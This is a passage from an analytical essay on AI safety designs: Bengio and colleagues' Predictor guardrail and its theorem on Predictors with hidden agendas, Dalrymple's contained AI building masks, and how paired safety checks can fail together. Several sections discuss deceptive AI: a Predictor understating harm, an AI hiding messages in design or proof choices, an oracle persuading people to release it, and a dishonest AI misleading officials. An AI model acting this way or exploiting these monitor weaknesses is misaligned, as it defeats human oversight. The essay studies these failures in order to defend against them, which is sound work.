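Log-odds are still useful because a limit on the absolute increase, say one percentage point, would stop the message for its poisoning risk but allow a release that raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to nearly one in a hundred. Designers could impose both limits, although Bengio and colleagues do not propose this. Designers also need to assess harms of very different frequency separately. If they defined the harm as "a poisoning or a fire", the combined probability would rise from just over 10 per cent to just over 20, the change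 would again be 0.81, and the rare harm would no longer affect the decision.

The design's numerical settings can also hide changes in the probability of rare harms. Because the log-odds of zero are infinite, the design raises any probability below a chosen floor to that floor before taking logarithms. With a floor of 1 in 100,000, the fire would have the same probability with and without the message, so the computed change would be zero. The design also stores each probability as a binary fraction with a fixed number of digits. Sixteen digits give steps of about 15 in a million, which is too coarse to distinguish 1 in a million from 3 in a million, while twenty digits give steps of about 1 in a million.

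Bengio and colleagues leave the designers to choose the floor, the number of digits, the definition of harm, the threshold for each release and a separate limit on the extra risk from the whole deployment. They acknowledge that defining harm well enough to withstand an AI searching for loopholes might amount to solving the alignment problem. But they argue that the definition need not be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system. That is a fair defence of their training method, but the operator depends on the guardrail and therefore on the definition.

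The rule also assumes that withholding is the safe option. In a power shortage it may not be. If too few households save power, the operator may have to disconnect customers, some of whom may need electricity for medical equipment. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases require a separate analysis of the threshold.

### Why training should not produce a Predictor that hides harm

The guardrail is useless if the Predictor has a hidden aim and understates the danger of anything that serves that aim. The main theorem in the July 2026 paper addresses this case. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the risk of the chosen harm by more than the limit for the whole deployment. They group all possible Predictors by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior, and ask what fraction of each group is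 dangerous before training starts.

Let *R* be the largest of those fractions, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any group. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. For example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

This step is simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. The case for a small *C* is that training never rewards an answer for its effects, and so gives no direct advantage to dangerous Predictors. The case for a small *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that supervises a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If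 1 per cent of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The argument about *C* is the more convincing of the two. Bengio and colleagues offer the tiny fraction only as an illustration and say that their theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, *R* could be far larger. A neural network that misjudges how lonely people react to one kind of reply will probably repeat the mistake with many users. If one such misjudgement caused all 10,000 errors, the fraction could be close to 1 per cent. The design tries to penalise shared errors by requiring training to give real weight to questions about harm, which should help if those questions resemble the ones that come up later.

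Nobody can compute *C* or *R* in practice. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones. If they found many, they would know that *R* is not small, but they could not conclude that *R* is small from finding none.

### What an honest Predictor can miss

The argument in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. The heating message is largely outside the argument because a single low estimate, which could be an honest mistake, is enough to release the message.

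The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, not by what actually happens. If the training data contain no sign that people burn charcoal indoors when they switch off their heating, the posterior may give that possibility almost no weight, in which case an honest Predictor will report a low risk. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect a hazard.

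They do argue that, with enough training, overconfident answers become rare among the questions people actually ask. Under their definition, a Predictor fails at level ρ if, for example, it gives a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ. With ρ at 1 per cent, a Predictor that answered one in a million when the posterior was one in a thousand would not count as failing, because the posterior is itself below 1 per cent. The result holds for any smaller ρ after enough training, but it does not specify how much is needed. It also allows for rare questions on which the Predictor remains overconfident, and questions about unprecedented harms may well be among them.

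Misuse is a separate problem, because a correct answer can help someone who wants to do harm. The guardrail may catch such a request, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Many releases that each meet the threshold can also add up to more risk than the designers allowed for the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues say designers have to check for each system that the total stays within that limit, or assume that it does.

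### Bounds that need the true theory on the list

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, an earlier paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), addresses the case in which the correct explanation looks improbable. Several theories fit the data and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm may hide a correct warning, while always acting on the most alarming estimate lets any far-fetched theory block every action. As a compromise, the paper proposes discarding theories that have become too improbable and acting on the most alarming one that remains.

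For the heating message, the theories might look like this:

| Theory about households | Posterior probability | Chance of a death if published |
|---|---|---|
| They put on warmer clothes | 90% | 0.1% |
| Some use portable gas heaters | 9% | 2% |
| Some burn charcoal indoors | 1% | 30% |

The posterior-weighted average chance of a death is 0.57 per cent. The cautious rule ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is 0.005, the rule keeps the charcoal theory and the estimate is 30 per cent, but if α is 0.05, the rule drops it and the estimate is 2 per cent.

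The 2024 paper proves that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the rule's estimate. For 95 per cent confidence and a prior probability of 1 per cent, α has to be below 0.0005. A weaker bound in the same paper avoids choosing α, but it divides by that same 0.0005 and gives a limit of 600 per cent here, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. A simpler bound holds only after enough independent observations from an unchanging source, which households that respond to messages and to one another do not provide.

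All these bounds fail if the true theory has no prior weight. If no person or system has proposed a theory that includes charcoal, no choice of α will help. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design gives every causal model that can be written down some prior weight, and strongly favours short ones. This formally meets the condition, but the weight can be too small to be useful. If each extra binary digit in a theory's description halves its weight, a theory that takes 1,000 digits starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The rule would then have to keep almost every alarming theory until the evidence against it was overwhelming.

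Some theories may remain impossible to tell apart no matter how much data there is. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm happens with one about when someone records it. Both fit equally well as long as the records are accurate. If coroners sometimes mistook carbon monoxide poisoning for heart failure, the Predictor could learn to forecast the cause of death recorded on the certificate instead of the actual cause.

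The 2024 paper also tested the rule on a simulated agent choosing among ten slot machines. A hidden pattern determined which features of a machine paid out, and all 1,024 possible patterns were equally likely at the start. A machine exploded if its payout was too high, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and the results are averages over 10,000 games.

When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. For values in between, the rule performed much like a guardrail that averaged over all the patterns, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the more complicated rule, even though the true pattern was always on the list and the agent could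 calculate the posterior over all 1,024 patterns. Neither condition holds for the heating message. These results suggest that designers will still face a trade-off between safety and usefulness, even if LawZero is right that its design involves none between accuracy and safety.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose the chance of power cuts tonight is 40 per cent if the operator publishes no forecast. If it does publish one, households save power, and the chance falls by 3 points for every 10 points in the forecast. Publishing a forecast of 40 per cent would therefore reduce the chance to 28 per cent. The only forecast that would still be right after publication is about 31 per cent.

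Bengio and colleagues say the software should release a forecast *q* only if *q* equals the probability that the Predictor gives assuming that the software releases *q*. The Predictor treats the release as an intervention that can change the future but not the past, so its estimate for each possible forecast is well defined. The difficulty is choosing which forecast to release.

In some cases several forecasts meet the condition. Suppose households ignore a forecast below 30 per cent but rush to charge their batteries at anything higher. The chance of power cuts is 10 per cent if they ignore the forecast and 60 per cent if they rush, so forecasts of 10 and 60 per cent would both be accurate. In other cases no forecast meets it, such as when households save power only if the forecast is at least 30 per cent, and this cuts the risk from 50 per cent to 10. The software can then release the forecast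 with the smallest error, 30 per cent, which is 20 points too high.

When several forecasts would be accurate, the 2026 design has the software around the Predictor choose between them, and that software must follow explicit rules that people have audited. One acceptable rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm, in this case 10 per cent. That seems sensible, but it means the operator is choosing between two futures for reasons other than accuracy. Because the choice is made outside the Predictor, people can at least see who made it and why.

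A later training run may include the outcome of a published forecast as an ordinary record, and that outcome could be hard to interpret. If the forecast warned of power cuts, an evening without them might mean the risk was always low, or that the forecast led people to save power.

Researchers have long known that an AI confined to answering questions can still affect the world. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles (2017)* considers an AI that might use its answers to persuade people to release it. One of the paper's two remedies is to let the AI choose only from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. A probability is also a very limited answer, but "60 per cent" could still start the rush to charge batteries. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says that AI forecasting is probably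 already having a small impact on markets because customers use it when they trade.

### How well AI predicts human affairs

AI systems have become much better at forecasting in the past two years. *ForecastBench (2024)* introduced a benchmark made up only of questions whose answers nobody knew when forecasters submitted their predictions. At that time, the best language models did worse than superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported in February 2026 that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

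The gap may have closed sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) explains that parity here means the two are "statistically indistinguishable". *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares earlier tournament successes to exhibition results and says the systems are sometimes overconfident.

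These tests measure how well a system predicts events such as elections, prices and new laws. The guardrail instead needs to compare what happens if the operator publishes a message with what happens if it does not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" about a year earlier, and that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions, and they were preparing a better test. Even a good answer to a conditional question can reflect coincidence rather than cause, as with the cold weeks in the heating example.

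Experiments avoid that confusion because researchers choose at random who receives a message. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. Predicting these effects is closer to what the guardrail needs than forecasting an election or, as Centaur does, predicting individual choices. But the experiments measured how a message changes the average answer to a survey, whereas the danger in the heating message comes from the few people who do something unusual.

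These results come from ordinary language models with search tools and some extra software, not from a Predictor. LawZero's research page lists theoretical papers and an experiment on whether ordinary language models can detect noise in their own internal activations, but no forecasting test of a prototype. Because the results show what ordinary models can do, they weaken the argument that Scientist AI is a route to better forecasts. The case for Scientist AI therefore rests more on honesty, which forecasting tournaments do not test.

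### Why average scores say little about rare harms

Forecasting benchmarks commonly use the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If a harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and a forecaster puts it at 1 in a million, this thousandfold error worsens the expected score on that question by only about 0.000001. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 that scored about 0.152 on ForecastBench questions, so a change of 0.000001 would be too small to notice.

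There are also too few questions to test forecasts of rare harms. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models (2025)*, one major comparison between AI and people used 200 questions, and another used about 100. If 200 independent events each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them happens. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a harm happens less than 3 times in a million, researchers would need about a million comparable cases in which it never happened. Many benchmark questions also have little to do with harm, such as the ones about chess ratings and podcast rankings that *AIA Forecaster (2025)* mentions.

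Estimates for more common harms can be tested. If the operator published the message in about 200 randomly chosen regions and weeks and withheld it in another 200, it would probably detect a rise in the chance of a poisoning death from 10 to 20 per cent. The result would also show whether the Predictor's two estimates were roughly right. No feasible experiment could check its estimates for the fire in this way.

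### Checking consistency instead of correctness

Formal methods can show that a set of probabilities about households is inconsistent, but not that any one of them is right. Ammann expects the same change for scientific models, from verifying correctness to checking consistency. Her thesis also mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, and the guardrail makes the same kind of comparison.

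For example, the chance of a death from carbon monoxide produced by burning charcoal cannot exceed the chance of a death from carbon monoxide, whatever its source. Similarly, if the Predictor gives a 30 per cent chance of power cuts, a 10 per cent chance of a death if they happen and a 1 per cent chance if they do not, the overall chance of a death must be 3.7 per cent. If it gives an overall chance of 1 per cent instead, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, though the check does not show which.

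A certificate can also show that a set of probabilities is consistent, meaning that some assignment of weights to possible states of the world reproduces every probability. If such an assignment exists for *n* probabilities, a list of at most *n* + 1 states is enough to show it. Finding the list can be hard, but a short program can check it.

Current forecasting systems often fail such tests because they answer each question separately. Yuan and colleagues tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, whether the probabilities of a full set of alternatives add up to 1, and whether a broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one. They then trained a small language model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind each one. This reduced the three kinds of inconsistency by 82 to 90 per cent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent. Without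 the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7 per cent.

In the same study, the researchers also had a language model reconcile the forecasts without special training. This removed every measured inconsistency but made the Brier score 4 per cent worse. A Predictor could likewise underestimate the charcoal risk in every related answer and still pass every check. Consistency checks are therefore useful for finding errors, but passing them is poor evidence that none remain. Someone must also specify how the questions are related, and Yuan and colleagues' method handles only those three relationships, in small groups of questions.

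Formal methods are more certain to be useful for the software around the Predictor, which is ordinary code in a bounded domain. Engineers could prove that no message goes out unless the software has obtained both estimates and compared them with the threshold, and that it uses the definition of harm that people approved. Such a proof would hold even if the estimates were wrong.

Ammann also proposes monitoring whether new observations agree with a model. If the Predictor gave a 1 per cent chance of a death in each of ten weeks and deaths occurred in two of them, the operator should doubt the estimate, because the chance of two or more such weeks would be only about 0.4 per cent if it were right. A single such fire would cast doubt on an estimate of one in a million, but only after a hundred people had died.

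## Splitting an open problem so that one part can be certified

No proof can show that an epidemic policy will work, but officials may be able to get a proof about a smaller system the policy depends on, such as a factory. With the problem split this way, the Predictor advises on the open question, people decide what to do, and engineers certify the product or controller that carries out the decision.

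### The mask factory

In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz said he struggled to see how a collection of small proofs could protect a whole society. Part of Dalrymple's answer was the factory verified to make only masks. Like masks, positive-pressure buildings, where air flows outwards through any gap, would keep infectious particles away from people. He imagined a superintelligent AI running a factory that makes such equipment, or a factory that builds more of these factories. Engineers would have to prove that the AI's robots were not making something else, such as drones, but would not have to prove anything about its intentions.

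A hypothetical face mask factory shows what the proof might involve. The factory has rolls of filter fabric, a press that cuts the fabric with a single fixed die, and a welder that attaches the ear loops. The AI sets the speed of the line, orders materials and schedules repairs. The press can cut only one shape whatever the AI commands, so the proof has few cases to cover. If the factory used general-purpose robot arms and 3D printers instead, engineers would have to rule out everything harmful those machines could make together, which might be impossible. Much of the safety therefore comes from the choice of machines.

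The specification could also require the materials to balance. If 42 kilograms of material go in and 10,000 masks weighing 4 grams each come out, the masks account for 40 kilograms and the other 2 should be in the waste bin, where someone can weigh them. The proof assumes that nobody changes the die or brings in another machine, so inspectors have to visit the building to check. For a factory that builds factories, engineers would also have to prove that every new one has the same limits.

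None of this shows that masks will contain a pandemic. They would do little against a disease that spreads through drinking water. If the disease spreads through the air, officials have to decide whether hospitals, care homes or bus drivers get the first masks, and people then have to wear them properly. The Predictor could estimate the probability that the disease is airborne, or that infections would fall faster if care homes got masks first, but officials would still have to decide whom they most owe protection. Dalrymple did not propose a Predictor for these questions when he described the factory, so that part is an inference from LawZero's design.

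The proof limits only the harm the factory can do. A factory that makes nothing, or makes masks nobody wears, would still satisfy it. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Dalrymple called such paralysis the most likely failure of his approach. He thought people could probably specify some valuable tasks without causing it. His example was robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. But he conceded such tasks might not be enough to end the period of acute danger from AI.

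### Tasks with only one right answer

If the AI also designs the mask, it has more freedom. If 1,024 designs meet the specification, the AI can send 10 bits of information by choosing one of them, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A detailed design with thousands of slightly adjustable measurements leaves room for a long hidden message or a deliberate weakness.

Dalrymple's remedy is to add criteria until only one design is best. The request might rank about 50 criteria, starting with cost, weight and filtering efficiency and going on to others such as the smoothest shape and the most uniform curvature. Many of these matter only as tiebreakers. Inside its container, the AI has to produce both the design and a proof that no other design ranks as high, which leaves it only the choice of whether to answer.

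This is much harder than showing that a design is acceptable, because the AI has to rule out every alternative. The choice of proof could also carry a message, since most theorems have many possible proofs. A program would therefore have to check the proof inside the container and release only the design. Withholding an answer is harmless only if people can manage without it. Dalrymple says that an AI that withholds its answer can do no harm, but if a hospital relied on the AI for tomorrow's medicine orders, a refusal at the wrong moment could hurt patients.

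Dalrymple's figure of 5 to 12 per cent of GDP for such tasks is a personal estimate from a podcast interview, and the automatic transcript carries a warning that it may contain errors. He gave no calculation and did not say which country's GDP he meant. Nobody appears to have published a basis for the figure or a challenge to it. For a GDP of £3 trillion, roughly the UK's, the range would be £150 billion to £360 billion a year.

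The nearest written figure is the hope in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis of more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value, but that is a different measure. If a confined AI made tasks now worth £150 billion a fifth cheaper, the gain would be £30 billion, which might be far less than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI could add. A chart in the thesis put the share after a successful programme at 20 per cent in reality and 6 per cent as people perceive it, but those numbers illustrated a simplified model of international cooperation and were not measurements.

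The GDP estimate also doesn't show how much work the split could cover, because many certified products don't need a unique answer. The mask factory makes only masks no matter how fast the AI runs the line, and a stock controller can safely choose among many orders.

### A medicine supply chain

A medicine supply chain passed only some of the tests for a bounded domain, so it is a good candidate for splitting. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview with the company behind the SAILS project, Vilkinsons said supply chains have social, economic and technical elements. Splitting the problem would mean certifying as much of the technical part as possible and leaving the rest to forecasts and human judgement.

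In an invented example, a regional warehouse supplies hospitals and pharmacies with a refrigerated medicine. It normally sends out 800 packs a day, and each evening an AI decides how many to order from a manufacturer abroad. The engineers assume that customers ask for at most 12,000 packs in any ten consecutive days, and that every order arrives in full before opening time on the tenth day after the warehouse places it. A fixed rule lets the AI order any amount that leaves a total of 13,500 to 16,000 packs in the fridge and on order.

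Once the rule has been in force for ten days, the warehouse provably cannot run out. On any evening, at least 13,500 packs are in the fridge or on order, and all the ordered packs will arrive by opening time on the tenth day. Customers can take at most 12,000 packs in those ten days, so at least 1,500 remain at the end of the tenth. The same argument applies to every evening. The fridge also never has to hold more than 16,000 packs. The AI can save on transport by ordering in larger batches, but it cannot cause a shortage by ordering badly.

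Engineers could also certify rules for storage and transport. For example, HASH reports that many customers require a minimum remaining shelf life, such as six months. The software can block the dispatch of any pack that is too close to its recorded expiry date or comes from a batch in quarantine. These rules affect the stock proof, because a shipment of 3,000 packs in quarantine is in the building but is no use to a patient. "Arrives in full" therefore has to mean that every pack is fit to use.

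Whether the two assumptions will hold is an open-world question. A rumour may lead patients to stock up, doctors may switch patients from a rival medicine that has become scarce, or a government may ban exports. HASH found that planners already correct forecasts by hand for such reasons, for example when COVID has distorted past data or their software does not yet include an expected tariff. The Predictor could instead estimate the probability that each assumption will fail in the next three months. These questions are more precise than "Will there be a shortage?", and the warehouse's records will later show the answers.

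Managers can use the estimates to choose the limits. Suppose the Predictor gives a 5 per cent chance that demand over some ten-day period will exceed 12,000 packs and a 1 per cent chance that it will exceed 18,000. Covering the higher limit takes another 6,000 packs and a larger fridge, so the managers have to decide whether the extra protection is worth the cost.

More stock only partly protects against an export ban, because nobody knows how long a ban will last. The estimate is more useful for deciding whether to arrange a second supplier in advance. HASH notes that a new supplier takes time to start, and that differing national rules often prevent companies from moving medicines between markets even when the products are chemically identical.

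### The contract between the two parts

An assume-guarantee contract can record how the open part of the problem connects to the certified part. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) defines the assumption as a set of disturbances the system may face, and the guarantee as a set of states and control actions it will stay within. For the warehouse, the disturbances are patterns of demand and delivery, and the guarantee covers the stock and the orders. The Predictor estimates whether the real disturbances will stay within the assumed set, and the proof shows that if they do, the stock and the orders will stay within the guaranteed set.

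Engineers should make the assumption as weak as the proof allows. A limit of 12,000 packs in ten days is weaker than a limit of 1,200 a day, because it allows every pattern of orders that the daily limit allows, and more. For example, a single Monday with 1,500 orders would break the daily limit without endangering the stock. The guarantee is the same under either limit. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) describes this kind of improvement, which engineers call refinement, as relaxing assumptions and reinforcing guarantees.

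*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020) shows that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can efficiently verify that a system satisfies a contract made up of linear inequalities. The warehouse's rules are sums and limits, so they should suit this method if the delivery time is fixed. But the paper's case study has only two vehicles, one keeping a safe distance behind the other. The paper leaves to future research how to check that contracts for many components together meet a contract for the whole system. A supply chain with dozens of companies would need that check.

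If customers order 15,000 packs in ten days, the proof is still correct, but it no longer rules out a shortage. *Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System* (2023), which applies contracts to a standard model of a power grid, notes that a false assumption voids every guarantee that relies on it, while other guarantees may still hold. In the warehouse, the fridge limit still holds during panic buying, because it requires only that customers do not send packs back. The quarantine rule also holds. The contract should therefore list the assumptions behind each guarantee separately.

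Each assumption also needs an alarm and a response that people have agreed in advance. The record for the warehouse might look like this:

| Assumption | What could break it | Predictor's estimate for three months | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 12,000 packs ordered in any ten days | Panic buying or a change in prescribing | 5% | Ten-day total passes 10,000 | Managers seek more supply; software protects the last 1,500 packs |
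| Every order arrives in full within ten days | An export ban | 2% | A delivery is late or short | Managers turn to a second supplier; software protects the last 1,500 packs |
| At most 150 urgent packs ordered a day | Doctors mark ordinary orders as urgent | 10% if there is a shortage | Urgent orders pass 100 a day | A pharmacist reviews each urgent order |

If demand doubled from 800 to 1,600 packs a day, the ten-day total would pass 10,000 on the third day and 12,000 on the sixth, giving the managers about three days to act. After that, the software might have to refuse ordinary orders to keep the last 1,500 packs for urgent ones. At 150 packs a day, that reserve would last ten days even if nothing else arrived. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis calls for this kind of backup, which does the job less well but stays safe in a wider range of situations.

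An export ban could take effect faster. When deliveries take the full ten days, the fridge might hold only 5,500 packs at the end of an ordinary day. If deliveries then stopped, the warehouse could fill every order for five days and urgent orders for ten more days. The alarm would sound at the first missed delivery, but the Predictor might have warned the managers weeks earlier, when the foreign government began to discuss a ban.

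The backup also has a weakness, because doctors decide which orders are urgent and have a reason to use the label more freely in a shortage. Pharmacies that expect rationing may also order early, which could cause the shortage that the rationing was meant to manage. The certified software would then contribute to making the assumption behind its proof false. To avoid this, managers should ask the Predictor about demand with the rationing rule in place, and ask again whenever they change the rule.

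### Whether the split is worth making

The main advantage is that people can check the certified claims. A regulator could follow the stock proof in a few minutes and then inspect the fridge. If the warehouse ran out anyway, its records would show whether the failed assumption concerned the demand limit, the supplier or the software. Vilkinsons told ARIA that 99 per cent accuracy is not good enough when a hospital could run out of a medicine. The proof rules out the AI's ordering mistakes as a cause of shortages, but not surges in demand or export bans.

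The mask factory would also be useful even if other people ran AI without restrictions. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that he no longer expects governments and companies to agree to slow down, and that he expects some rogue AI. Masks could protect people from an engineered disease even if its designer had used an AI outside any container. But this strategy depends on finding a narrow product that works as a defence, and it is hard to think of one that would protect people from a persuasive fraud.

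Critics can fairly object that the split moves the dangerous judgement into the choice of task and assumptions. Suppose a dishonest AI persuaded officials that an airborne disease spreads through water. They might then certify a factory that makes only water filters, even though the proof could be flawless. Misleading officials in this way would help the AI far more than anything it could hide in the design of a mask. Letting people make the final decision offers little protection if all their information comes from the same AI, so they need independent evidence about the disease as well as the Predictor's estimate.

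Honest mistakes could do similar damage. Vilkinsons says a supply chain that looks like a 10-step process may have 50 steps, 20 branches and several procedures for exceptions. His colleague Ciaran Morinan adds that people can use the words "model" and "specification" for completely different things and take a while to notice. If the manufacturer thought "in full" included packs in quarantine, the stock proof would depend on an assumption the manufacturer had never agreed to meet. Ammann wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and fair ways for those affected to decide how much risk is acceptable. Both are still research aims.

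This objection is a good reason to examine the choice of task closely, but a weaker reason to reject the split. Officials have to choose between masks and water filters whether or not anyone certifies the factory. Certification at least prevents the AI from using the factory to make something else. But officials may wrongly treat the factory's certificate as evidence that their policy is right.

The more serious limitation is that much valuable work cannot be narrowed in this way. A medical consultation or a diplomatic negotiation would lose most of its value if someone had to specify the acceptable outputs in advance. Even at the top of Dalrymple's range, tasks with unique answers make up only 12 per cent of GDP. Looser contracts, like the one for the warehouse, could cover some of the remaining work, but for the rest organisations will have to use AI without a certificate or not use it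 at all. The split is therefore most useful when people already know which product or controller they need.

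## How to work out whether the combined errors add up or cancel

In the warehouse example, the Predictor gave a 5 per cent chance that demand would exceed its limit within three months and a 2 per cent chance that a delivery would be late or short. The proof rules out a shortage if neither happens, so the chance of a shortage is at most 5 + 2 = 7 per cent. This upper bound holds even if export bans cause panic buying, because any overlap only makes the true figure smaller. Multiplying the chances is riskier because it assumes the failures are independent. It gives a 0.1 per cent chance that both assumptions fail, but the chance would be 2 per cent if every export ban caused panic buying.

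Whether to add or multiply the error probabilities depends on how the Predictor and the proof are combined. If the proof rests on a model that the Predictor supplied, the two are in series and the probabilities add, because an error in either can lead to harm. If each checks the same action separately and either can block it, they are in parallel and the probabilities multiply, because a harmful action gets through only if both miss it.

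### A proof that rests on the Predictor's model

Suppose the Predictor supplies a set of models for the grid, and engineers prove that the chance of harm is at most one in a million under every model in the set. The Predictor leaves one in a thousand of its probability outside the set. The total chance of harm is then at most

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × *h*

Here *h* is the chance of harm if the real grid is outside the set. If nothing is known about *h*, it might be 1, and the total is about one in a thousand. A proof a thousand times stronger would lower the total only from 0.1001 to 0.1000 per cent, but halving the probability that the grid is outside the set would nearly halve it. A backup controller reduces *h* instead, and if it can handle nine out of ten of the cases outside the set, the total falls to about one in ten thousand.

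Each further step in the series adds a term. Someone may mistranslate the Predictor's English description into equations, or install a controller that differs from the one in the proof. If the chances of these mistakes are 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000, and there is no backup, the total rises to about 1 in 625. By writing out the terms, engineers can at least see where to put their effort, which in this case is the set of models.

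The one-in-a-thousand figure is only the Predictor's estimate. Like the bounds in the heating example, it leaves out any cause that none of the Predictor's hypotheses include. Adding a hypothesis called "something else" is of limited help, because updating a hypothesis requires knowing how probable it makes the data, and "something else" makes no prediction. Its probability therefore depends on the person who sets it.

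### Two checks on the same action

Suppose an AI that manages the household batteries proposes an action, such as a price cut at 8 p.m. A verifier blocks the action unless it can prove that the frequency will stay within limits, and the Predictor's guardrail blocks it if the estimated risk is too high. Of every 10,000 harmful proposals, each check misses 100.

If the misses are independent, the verifier misses 1 per cent of the 100 harmful actions that the Predictor misses, so one harmful action in 10,000 gets past both. Dalrymple and colleagues describe multiplying failure rates in the same way for redundant components, such as a car's different sensors or several AI models that screen for malicious inputs, but only if the failures are independent.

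Reliability engineers often correct for dependence with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures has a cause that makes both components fail, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each check misses a fraction *q* of harmful actions, the fraction that both miss is

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

If *q* is 1 per cent and β is a tenth, each check misses 100 of every 10,000 harmful actions. Ten of those misses are shared, and the other 90 from each check overlap by chance in about 0.8 cases. Nearly 11 of the 10,000 harmful actions, or about 0.11 per cent, therefore get past both checks.

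| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Harmful actions that pass both checks, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 50 |
| All | 100 |

Leaving out a human response can cause errors in both the verifier's model and the Predictor. If the verifier's model assumes that the battery owners respond gradually to the price cut, instead of all at once, the proof succeeds. The Predictor was trained on data from years when few households had batteries, so it may also predict a gradual response. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. A proof based on the old driving behaviour and a Predictor trained on records of it would both be too optimistic.

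The dependence is worse if the Predictor also supplied the verifier's models. A response missing from the Predictor's list is then missing from both checks, so the second check does not reduce the risk from that hazard.

Checks can also fail together when nothing connects them. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some cases are harder than others, so when one check fails, the case is more likely to be a hard one and the other check is more likely to fail too. Suppose 5 per cent of harmful proposals cause harm through people's reactions. Each check misses 18 per cent of these and 0.1 per cent of the rest, and within each group the misses are independent. Each check then misses about 1 per cent of harmful proposals overall, but 0.16 per cent get past both, about sixteen times the 0.01 per cent expected from multiplying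 the two rates. That is still only about a sixth of what either check misses alone, so a second check can be well worth having even when its errors are far from independent.

### When multiplying is justified

Littlewood and Rushby found one case in which engineers can multiply probabilities. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

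For the simple system, they consider the chance that it contains any fault, rather than how often it fails. It either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the emergency, so a fault is no more likely when the complex system fails. If the complex system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple one is faulty, both fail on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. The true figure may be lower, since a faulty system can still work on a particular demand.

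In the grid example, the verifier would be the simple system and the Predictor the complex one. This is probably the best argument for expecting the two approaches to correct each other. However, "no faults" here has to mean that the verifier never passes a harmful action in the real world, so the 1 in 100 must include the chance that the world model leaves out something important. For a system that depends on people, 1 in 100 would be optimistic.

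Littlewood and Rushby also warn that the multiplication works only when both numbers are known. If engineers are unsure of them, the same doubt may affect both. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that households will keep behaving as they have in the past. If they do, the Predictor misses 0.1 per cent of harmful actions, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the verifier's model is flawed. If they change, the figures are 10 and 50 per cent. The weighted averages are 1.09 and 5.9 per cent, and multiplying them gives 0.064 per cent. The correct method is to multiply within each case and then average the results, which gives 0.50 per cent, nearly eight times as much.

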